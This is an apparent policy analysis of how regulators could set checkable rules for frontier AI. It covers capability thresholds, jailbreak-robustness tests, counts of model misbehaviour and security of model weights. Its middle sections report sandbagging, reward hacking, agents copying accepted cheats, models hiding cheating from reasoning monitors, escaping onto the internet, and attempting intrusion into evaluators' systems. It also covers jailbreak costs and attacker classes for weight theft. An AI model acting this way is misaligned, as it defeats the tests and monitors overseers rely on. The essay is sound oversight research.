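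The wording of a law could reverse the finding. Under California's law, a model can pose a catastrophic risk by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing such weapons, unless the information is publicly available in much the same form. In the Amazon study, experts judged at least 19% of the rated material to be expert-level for every type of weapon, and up to 69% for some. An inspector looking for expert-level advice might therefore be worried about all four types, while one looking for uplift would be worried about only one.

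Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its evidence allows. The company gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, using either its own model, Beam, or a Chinese one, Kimi K3. It concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the sample was small, one result was a major outlier, and the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant. A trial this small can easily miss a real effect, and comparing two models can't by itself show that either is harmless.

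Using a rival model as the baseline also lets risk build up over successive releases. Suppose regulators accept any model that is no more than 10% more helpful to an attacker than the best one already available. After eight releases, each at that limit, the newest model would be more than twice as helpful as the first baseline model (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1), though every developer passed. A rule on marginal risk therefore needs a fixed baseline as well, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2023.

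### Scores that depend on the tester

N-5's score of 31% is based on one attempt at each problem. Some developers instead count a problem as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' reported methods with the Code's requirements, records this kind of scoring in weapons tests. Allowing five attempts would leave N-5's score at 31% if it solves the same 62 problems every time, but would raise it to 84% (1 − 0.69^5) if it has a 31% chance on every problem at every attempt. Two inspectors who allow different numbers of attempts could therefore both score the model correctly and still place it on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

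Neither method is always right, because an expert who can recognise a correct answer benefits from five attempts, while a novice may not know which of the five to follow. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices using them, which suggests that the novices missed some of what the models could do. METR reports that 40% of those with AI in the laboratory trial never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. The Code's requirement to match likely misusers suggests which method to use in each scenario, but a rule would also have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of computing allowed.

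Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When models did worse than experts, a low score was useful evidence of safety. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Once models outperform experts, a developer can no longer use the benchmark to rule out danger, and can learn little from a further rise from 90% to 95% about how much the danger has increased.

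Developers respond by writing harder tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes several that OpenAI used in November. In one, the model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised the answers, but 21 experiments are a small sample on which to base a pass mark, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST similarly tests models on data withheld from their developers, although it is starting with models that interpret images.

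### Models that recognise a test

A secret question bank doesn't help if the model can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The score was how often a model would rate a random test example as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 83%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

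The study didn't show that models hid what they could do. But a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the capability. The Code asks signatories to minimise the risk of this behaviour, known as "sandbagging", and to give testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for inability.

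Extra training is one practical way to check whether a model is hiding an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good worked examples was often enough to bring the ability back. An inspector could ask a developer to run the same check on N-5 and treat a sudden jump in its score as a warning. The method might fail against a model that resists the training, so a clean result would be reassuring but not conclusive.

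A high score is therefore better evidence of what a model can do than a low one. If the questions haven't leaked, a model that solves 80% of hard problems is able to solve them. A score of 20% may mean that the model is weak, badly prompted or deliberately underperforming. A rule that treats high scores as proof of capability and low scores as a reason to investigate further would fit the evidence better than a rule with one pass mark for both.

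### Tiers and safety margins

The Code requires developers to set measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It doesn't say where any tier should begin. CSET (2025) notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and that before the Code, companies had left almost all of their thresholds undefined. It says that making developers commit in advance offers some protection, because they can't then quietly adjust the limit when a model is ready to launch.

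Each developer must also add a safety margin that is "appropriate" to the risk. The margin should allow for factors such as poor elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that might fail. The Code gives no formula for the margin, and the size a developer chooses can determine whether the risk counts as acceptable.

For N-5, Larkfield added ten points to the score for better prompting and got 41%. Because the test has only 200 problems, the score has a 95% interval of about six points either way, and using the top of that interval would bring the total to 47%. If Larkfield's previous model gained five points from new tools in the six months after release, a cautious inspector would add those too, reach 52% and require the extra safeguards. Larkfield could answer that all three errors are unlikely to be at their worst together. Combining them as independent errors (√(6² +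 10² + 5²) ≈ 13) and adding the result to the original 31% gives 44%, which is below the threshold.

Both calculations are defensible, so a rule should state which one to use. It could require the developer to add the upper end of the sampling error to the largest gain that outside testers or later tools have produced on its earlier models. Different inspectors would then calculate the same margin from the same records. This would not settle whether 50% is the right threshold, which depends on how much risk society will accept.

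### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

The American state laws specify in numbers how large a catastrophe must be, but they set no tolerable probability. They cover a "foreseeable and material" risk without quantifying either term. A developer that estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a million a year and another that estimates it at one in a hundred could both comply by describing their risks truthfully. The Code leaves the tolerable probability equally open, since it accepts estimates such as "moderate" as well as numerical probabilities.

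Other industries have gone further.

| Field | Event | Target | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large airliners | A single type of system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft | About one in a billion per flight hour | Makers must show it to get a design certified |
| US nuclear reactors | Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year | A benchmark for the regulator's decisions |
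| UK nuclear sites | Accidents that kill 100 people or more | At most 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million | A guide for inspectors |
| Frontier AI in the US states | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None | None |

The European aviation regulator based its limit on accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulator reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so their systems should cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. It then assumed, by its own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 types of failure that could destroy it, and divided the total among them, which allows each type to occur at most once per billion flight hours.

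AI regulators can be just as open about choosing a number, but they lack the accident records needed to support it. Engineers can also test a valve thousands of times and combine the failure rates of a system's parts. A model's dangerous uses, however, depend on people who look for weaknesses and try another method when one fails.

Even in aviation, numerical risk estimates depend on the assumptions behind them. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the plane's flight-control software, but they couldn't do so in two crashes that killed 346 people.

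### Estimating the risk from AI

A risk model for AI starts with the number of people who seriously attempt an attack, multiplied by each one's chance of success. If, for illustration, 200 people a year attempt a biological attack and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, one attack would succeed every 50 years on average. If AI raised that chance by the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for a laboratory task, the interval would shorten to about 35 years. The low end of their range gives 68 years and the high end gives 19. The number of attempts matters even more, because nobody knows whether it is 20 or 2,000, and the interval differs a hundredfold between the two.

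*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents more detailed versions, in the form of nine models of cyberattacks. The researchers divided each attack into steps and asked human experts, and language models simulating experts, how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. They then ran many simulations to show how uncertainty in these estimates affects the result. This method links test scores to harm, which most safety frameworks do by intuition, but it still relies on opinions.

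Forecasters have tried the same for biology. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on models and on orders of synthetic DNA. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 1,200 times the UK's upper level for the yearly risk of a nuclear accident that kills 100 people. If the experts are even roughly right, society is tolerating a much higher risk from AI than it would license in a nuclear power station.

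In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles. Their estimates moved much closer together once they had seen the laboratory trial's results and one another's forecasts. The evidence may have persuaded them, or they may have copied each other.

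The main objection to a legal limit on risk is that it would be less precise than it looks. If a rule allowed a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe each year, two inspectors with the same file could produce estimates a hundred times apart, and a developer could choose whichever assumptions put it under the limit. Supporters can fairly reply that a developer who calls a risk "low" has made the same assumptions without stating them. Writing them down lets an outsider find the one that most affects the estimate.

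*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which developers would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. A regulator would then not have to make the uncertain judgement about risk separately for each model. It could publish one risk model with its assumptions, derive a threshold score from it and apply that threshold to every developer. Inspectors would check only the test score and the margin. If a new laboratory trial found that AI helped 15% more novices to finish the task, the agency would lower the threshold for everyone instead of arguing with each company about what the trial meant for its model.

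## Requirements for safeguards and model behaviour

When a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to add safeguards against misuse, and an agency needs a way to tell whether they work. A rule might also require the model to behave as its developer intends when nobody is misusing it. Larkfield's N-5 could refuse every request for help with a virus and still cheat when an engineer asks it to repair a program, for example by deleting the tests that the program fails.

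### What the Code leaves to the inspector

The Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, addresses both subjects in general terms.

| Subject | The Code's words | What an inspector would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" | Who the attackers are, how long they have, what counts as success and how much success is too much |
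| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | How often a model may ignore an instruction before control stops being reliable |
| Deception | "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others" | How many false statements are systematic, and whether mistakes count |

Only the first is a direct requirement. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control and keep it acceptable, and deception is one possible source of that risk. They must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and may also include how it tends to behave. A developer could therefore follow the Code without setting a limit on how often its model lies or disobeys.

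The definition of deception doesn't mention intent. If a chatbot regularly invents court cases, it systematically creates false beliefs in the lawyers who trust it. Inspectors might disagree about whether to call that deception or poor accuracy.

The drafters describe those who might steal a model as a team of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They give no such description of the people who might try to prompt a model into helping with an attack.

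### A draft rule for safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A "universal" jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. An agency could write a rule for N-5 along these lines:

- Three professional testers get 40 hours each, 20,000 queries in total and an ordinary customer account.
- The agency gives them 100 harmful requests on one subject, which the developer hasn't seen.
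- The testers succeed if they find a single method that gets answers at least 80% as accurate as those of an unprotected version of N-5.
- The safeguards pass if no more than 5% of such teams would succeed.

The third condition adapts a measure already used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looks for jailbreaks that bring a model's accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the second's. The second system would have passed a test limited to five hours, but both would probably have failed with the 120 hours in the draft rule. AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so whether a system passes depends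 largely on how many hours of testing the rule sets.

An agency could also set the budget in money. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under a rule with a $10,000 budget, the first two models would have passed and the other two would have failed.

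The number of attempts an attacker can make matters as much as their time or money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model released in September, counts a defence against a budget of *n* attempts as successful only if all *n* fail. OpenAI reports that in a separate set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries would get past Astra's refusals 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10) and past Sol's more than 99% of the time. OpenAI puts further filters around its models, so a rule should require tests of the whole product that customers use.

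The 5% limit is the expensive part to test. If one team tries and fails, the agency learns little about how the next would do. To be 95% confident that fewer than one team in 20 would succeed, the agency would need 59 separate teams to try and all fail (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). At $14,000 a team, that would cost about $826,000 for one subject. A large developer could afford it, but might struggle to find 177 qualified testers. Automated attackers are cheaper, but 59 runs of the same program are likely to miss the same weaknesses.

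### Disputes about what counts as a jailbreak

Events in June 2026 showed why the rule has to define success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and other companies had also broken the safeguards and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), the Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access. The company called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

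Both sides could have been right about the facts. A method that works on three requests out of 100 isn't universal, but it may be enough if one of the three answers is what an attacker needs. The draft rule would miss such a method. Anthropic has since pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a four-part scale. Quartz (2026) lists the parts as how much capability the attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easily others could discover it. An agency could use such a scale to add a second test, for narrow but severe failures, but it would still have to choose the score at which a developer must withdraw its model.

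### What a pass would leave out

A pass would apply only to the attacks that testers knew at the time. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an unchanged product that passed in January could have failed in March. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker needs very few resources. The ten-minute break in AISI's comparison used a weakness that was already public. A rule would therefore need to require regular retests and set a deadline for fixing each new weakness.

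Passing a test on one subject is also weak evidence of safety on another. AISI found that systems were much better defended against biological misuse than against misuse in most other subjects, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Each subject therefore needs its own test and a limit on refusals of harmless requests, like the limit in China's standard. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's filters and accepts that they block some legitimate work as a result.

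The draft rule doesn't suit models whose weights anyone can download. Users can easily remove the trained refusals as well as the filters, and the developer can't repair their copies. If testers had the same freedom, nearly every open model with dangerous abilities would fail. Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on open models of proteins in October 2026 and found it effective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. Until it becomes more durable, a robustness rule for open models would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of models above some level of capability. Legislators who want such a ban should debate it openly instead of imposing it through a requirement that models be "robust".

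Strong safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Governments and companies can use those months to repair vulnerable software, but the danger remains even if a developer passes the test.

### Counting how often a model misbehaves

The obvious way to measure a model's own behaviour is to give it many tasks and record the rate at which it lies, cheats or exceeds its permissions. A common form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

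AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes such a count from July 2026. The models had to find hidden text in a simulated computer network without breaking the rules of the exercise. Every model AISI analysed tried to cheat in some test runs, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, as The Decoder reported. AISI used another model to detect the cheating and treats the figures as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

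With a pass mark of 10%, the two Anthropic models would have passed and the three OpenAI models would have failed. But the rate counts very different acts equally. Some models searched the internet for solutions. In one test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. Officials would surely find one such attempt less acceptable than a hundred internet searches.

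Two sets of tests can also rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so it concluded that Astra was better aligned. Later that month, AISI found that in simulations Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, because the tasks differed. A rule based on such tests would therefore have favoured or penalised Astra depending on whose tests it used.

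Serious misbehaviour may also be too rare for a test to catch. After its models got onto the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its records and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious or worse. A test of 10,000 ordinary runs would almost certainly have found no such incident. The circumstances of the incidents were far more informative than their average rate, because all four occurred in tests from the same supplier, which had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online.

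Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied those circumstances directly in *Propensity Inference*, measuring how 12 features of a model's environment affect unauthorised behaviour. AISI says such work is needed because earlier tests that searched for bad behaviour couldn't show how common it is in ordinary use, and because a model that deleted important files during a test may have misunderstood conflicting instructions.

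### Cheating that spreads between agents

Those circumstances also include other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to get round the tests and to report a task they couldn't complete.

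When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The same model would pass a 10% limit if tested alone but fail it in a team where a cheat had visibly passed. A single sentence could also raise the rate. Of 68 lone agents who read that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 agents who were not given that sentence and worked in teams with no earlier work to copy.

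Catching cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest agent worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but much less well afterwards.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a regulator could use an experiment like this to distinguish between models. But models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments also covered only programming, mostly used one model and usually began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on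 to a second problem.

Vaid recommends that evaluators let a model see other agents' graded work. An agency could require this now and compare the model's results with its results when working alone. A pass mark would be premature because it would depend on the size of the team, the problem and the wording of the instructions, and nobody knows which combination best represents real use.

### Looking for hidden goals

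Auditors examine a model's goals to find out why it misbehaves, or whether it would if it had the chance. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only the access a customer would have, failed.

That is good evidence that audits can work, but Anthropic knew there was something to find. If auditors find nothing in N-5, it may have no hidden goal, or they may have missed it. Suppose one model in ten had a hidden goal and auditors caught three-quarters of those models, with no false alarms. About 2.7% of the models with a clean audit would still have a hidden goal. Nobody knows either rate for real models, so an inspector can't convert a clean audit into a level of risk. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls tests for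 misalignment "still nascent" and considers them much harder than capability tests, because they must establish what a model will do, not just what it can do.

Interpretability research studies the numbers inside a model while it works, and might eventually reveal what a model conceals in its answers. Vaid tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a probe, a simple detector trained to recognise the pattern of internal activity that appeared when the instructions permitted cheating. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model scored 0.49 when shown a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 when shown the same cheat without a label. This is consistent with the model treating acceptance as partial permission, although the margins of error overlap.

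A probe reading of 0.49 would be of little use to an inspector, because it isn't a probability of cheating and each new model would need its own probe. Probes are more useful when developers have many confirmed examples to check them against. For instance, OpenAI uses similar detectors to spot customers who are attempting cyberattacks. Nobody has a comparable collection of models with confirmed hidden goals, apart from those that researchers made for experiments.

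### Reading a model's reasoning

A monitor can also search a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat. However, AISI compared this reasoning with the models' actions and found that models often cheated without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides how much to write. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

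The reasoning that models write out is also becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra controls what it writes there better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the monitors missed it. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of these results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, warned, according to Forkast, that larger models that do more of their thinking without writing it down could make this kind of monitoring impossible.

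A pass mark might make things worse. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded a model during training for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer that had to keep suspicious reasoning below 1% would have a reason to train its model this way, and the regulator would lose the evidence it was trying to use. It would be safer to require developers to report any decline. Under the Code, developers should already tell the AI Office about changes such as reasoning becoming harder for people to read.

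### Regulating behaviour before a test exists

One response to these problems is to wait, since a pass mark set today could soon be wrong, and the Code's drafters acknowledge that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". The case for waiting is good for a limit on deception. It is less convincing for safeguards, because testers with a fixed budget can already distinguish a system they can break in ten minutes from one that takes them hours.

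Others would, in the meantime, have the law require developers to run tests, record the results and explain the limits of their safeguards, without setting a score they must reach. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally, and paused work that didn't meet its new controls. An inspector could check when such a test was run and whether the work was paused. These requirements would also produce the data that researchers need to design a valid test. But a developer can meet all of them and still release a model that deceives people.

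A third view is that uncertainty should count against the developer, which profits from the model and has the best access to it. The Code partly adopts this view. Its signatories invoke the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete, but each company decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable. If the AI Office made that decision, and no test could show that a model wasn't deceptive, officials would have to refuse every model or decide which companies to trust. The government faced a similar problem in the Fable 5 dispute, when it acted against the model before there was any agreement on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify action.

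The burden would be more manageable if it applied to each permission a model is given rather than to the whole model. Before Larkfield lets N-5 use the open internet, spend money or change other companies' software, it could be required to show how the model behaved with that permission in tests, both alone and alongside other agents. If the evidence is poor, N-5 would not get the permission but could still answer questions. Two inspectors could check which permissions the model has and whether Larkfield ran the tests. They might still disagree about whether the results were good enough, but a wrong decision would affect only one permission.

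Regulators could also start with the narrowest part of the Code's wording, the ability to shut a model down. Testers could order N-5 to stop at random points in 3,000 varied tasks and count how often it carried on. If it stopped every time, they could be 95% confident that it would ignore fewer than one in 1,000 such orders under those conditions. This would test one important behaviour precisely, though N-5 might respond differently in settings the testers hadn't tried.

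## Protection of model weights

Filters, refusals and monitoring work only while the developer controls the model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without these safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. This would be true of Larkfield's N-5 even if its safeguards had passed every test.

Stealing a model is also much cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. According to RAND, a leading model had already leaked irretrievably once, and perhaps twice.

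### What the Code requires

Appendix 4 of the Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, is the most checkable part of any frontier AI rule. It lists 25 security objectives and at least one measure for achieving each. These are some of the more exact ones:

| Measure | What an inspector can check | What the Code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A secure registry of every device and location that stores weights | Whether a copy on the network appears in the registry | Whether partial or compressed copies count |
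| Encryption with at least 256-bit security during storage and transport | Settings on disks and network links | When encryption is "appropriate" |
| Multi-factor authentication, and a check of who has access at least every six months | Login settings and dates of checks | How many people may have access |
| Isolation of running models in "sandboxes" | Whether the sandbox blocks a test program | How strong the isolation must be |
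| Background checks on people who could read or change the weights | Personnel records | What the checks cover and who fails |
| Regular security reviews by outsiders | Contracts and reports | Whether the developer's own expertise is good enough to do without them |

Inspectors could disagree about whether a developer meets the encryption measure, even though it looks like the most exact one. AES-256, a common encryption method, meets the specified strength, but the method two computers use to agree on a key when they connect often provides only about 128-bit security. An inspector could accept the link because of AES-256 or fail it because of the key exchange. Neither strength is practical to break by guessing, so a thief would try to steal the key, or copy the weights after the developer has decrypted them to run the model.

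The Code exempts a model from all these measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and N-5 might be worse than an open model at coding and better at virology. Because open models trail closed ones by only months on cyber tasks, a developer might be able to claim the exemption within a year of release.

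### The attackers that developers must stop

Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The outsiders are the team described earlier, about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. According to the glossary, they also have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

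This nearly matches the third of RAND's five classes of attacker, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces in full. RAND pairs each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget | In the Code's minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 | Yes |
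| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Yes |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Yes |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, one year | $10 million | No |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | No |

If "several months" means six, the attackers described in the Code put in 60 person-months of work, compared with 1,200 for those at SL4. SL4 attackers also have a state's legal protection and can intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. There are only a few frontier developers, so a state could attack all of them.

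A signatory has to plan for state attackers only if it expects them, and planning for them is expensive. The AI Office could prevent arguments about whether a signatory should expect them by naming a capability tier at which every developer must assume that a state will attack.

The Code's description of the attackers will also become outdated. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. Ten professionals who each direct dozens of AI agents may soon be able to do what once took 100 people. The AI Office would therefore need to specify which AI tools the ten professionals are assumed to have, and update the list as models improve.

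### How an inspector would check the registry

The registry is a good measure to work through because its objective is accountability for "all copies", which it would not meet if even a few were missing. Suppose N-5 has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, so a full copy takes up 2 terabytes.

| Evidence to ask for | What the inspector does with it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The registry as it stood on a date the inspector chooses | Matches entries to real devices | No registry, or entries that match no device |
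| A scan of servers, backups, cloud accounts and staff computers | Looks for copies that the registry omits | Any complete copy of N-5 outside the registry |
| Records of deleted copies | Checks whether a sample has really gone | A "deleted" copy that still exists |
| The alert log | Has an engineer copy a harmless dummy file, marked as weights, to an unmanaged laptop | No alert |

The last check covers a neighbouring measure, which requires alerts when somebody copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage.

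The inspector has to draw the sample from the scan, because a sample from the registry can't include copies that the registry omits. If the registry omits 2% of the copies on Larkfield's network, a random sample of 150 from the scan would include at least one unregistered copy about 95% of the time (1 − 0.98^150). The inspector should also run the scan or watch someone run it, since Larkfield could otherwise leave out a server that holds unregistered copies.

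The AI Office would first need to define "copy". Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, split large models across several machines, and make compressed versions that may be a quarter of the size. A workable definition would be any set of files from which someone could run N-5 or a compressed version of it.

Larkfield could pass all these checks and still store its weights carelessly. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, some developers still have weights on researchers' laptops. If Larkfield kept compressed copies of N-5 on 60 laptops and listed every copy, its registry would be complete, and an inspector would have to object under other measures, such as those on encryption and access limits.

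### Why security rules can be more exact

The Code's drafters could be more specific about security than about dangerous capabilities because companies have protected valuable files for decades. RAND lists 38 methods of stealing weights and found real-world examples of the vast majority. The experts it consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, and their disagreements about SL3 were mostly over details. Auditors already check companies against general security standards, and much of that work applies to AI developers.

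Regulators also have experience of enforcing security in dangerous industries. A separate RAND report draws on the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors to identify four elements that a compliance system needs: capable institutions, security requirements, checks and enforcement. Appendix 4 provides many of the security requirements for weights.

Inspectors can also check how well a model's weights are protected without predicting what the model will do. For example, they can find out whether a password alone gives access to the server that holds N-5's weights without knowing whether N-5 could help someone make a virus.

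### Meeting the list without being secure

A company can complete a security checklist and still be easy to steal from, because a thief needs only one weakness. RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defences against another. For example, attackers broke into the password company LastPass through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee's copy was out of date. An inspector who checked only the company's own machines would have missed the outdated software.

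RAND also describes the opposite danger, that a company under a very flexible framework can follow the instructions and remain insecure because nobody has told it what good security involves. The Code is meant to avoid both problems by giving an objective with each measure. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report. Larkfield could, for instance, keep its encryption keys in a separate hardware device instead of the type of security chip the Code names. An inspector would then have to judge whether the device protects the keys equally well, which takes more skill than checking for the chip.

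The list is also only a minimum. Signatories must take appropriate measures to meet their Security Goal, "including" those in the appendix, and the glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set. If Larkfield adopted every listed measure and ten skilled criminals could still steal N-5, it would not have met the Code.

The AI Office could test this fairly directly by having Larkfield hire ten professionals to spend several months trying to steal a decoy file, with a budget of €1 million. A large developer could afford this, and a successful theft would prove that the defences had failed. An unsuccessful attempt would be weaker evidence that they work, because a single failure rules out only a success rate above 95%, at the usual level of confidence. The team's notes on how far it got would be more informative. Hired testers also can't threaten an employee's family, as a criminal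 might.

### Security clauses in other rules

| Rule | What it requires for weights | Attacker it describes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Specific measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives | Ten professionals, and insiders | Voluntary |
| California and New York | A published account of the developer's practices | "Internal or external parties" | Binding |
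| UK cyber security code | "Proportionate protections" | None | Voluntary |
| China's GB/T 45654 | Separate environments for training and for running the service | None | Recommended |

The California Legislature devotes one line to weights in its list of ten topics that a safety framework must cover. A large developer must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer. The New York State Legislature uses the same line but requires the description to be "in detail", as it does for the other topics. Neither legislature lists any measures, so the attorney general can enforce very little against a developer that promises only "industry-standard controls". "Unreleased" is also unclear. It probably means weights that the developer hasn't published, but a lawyer could argue that it excludes any model already on sale. Developers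 may redact the security details, so outsiders can't compare their defences.

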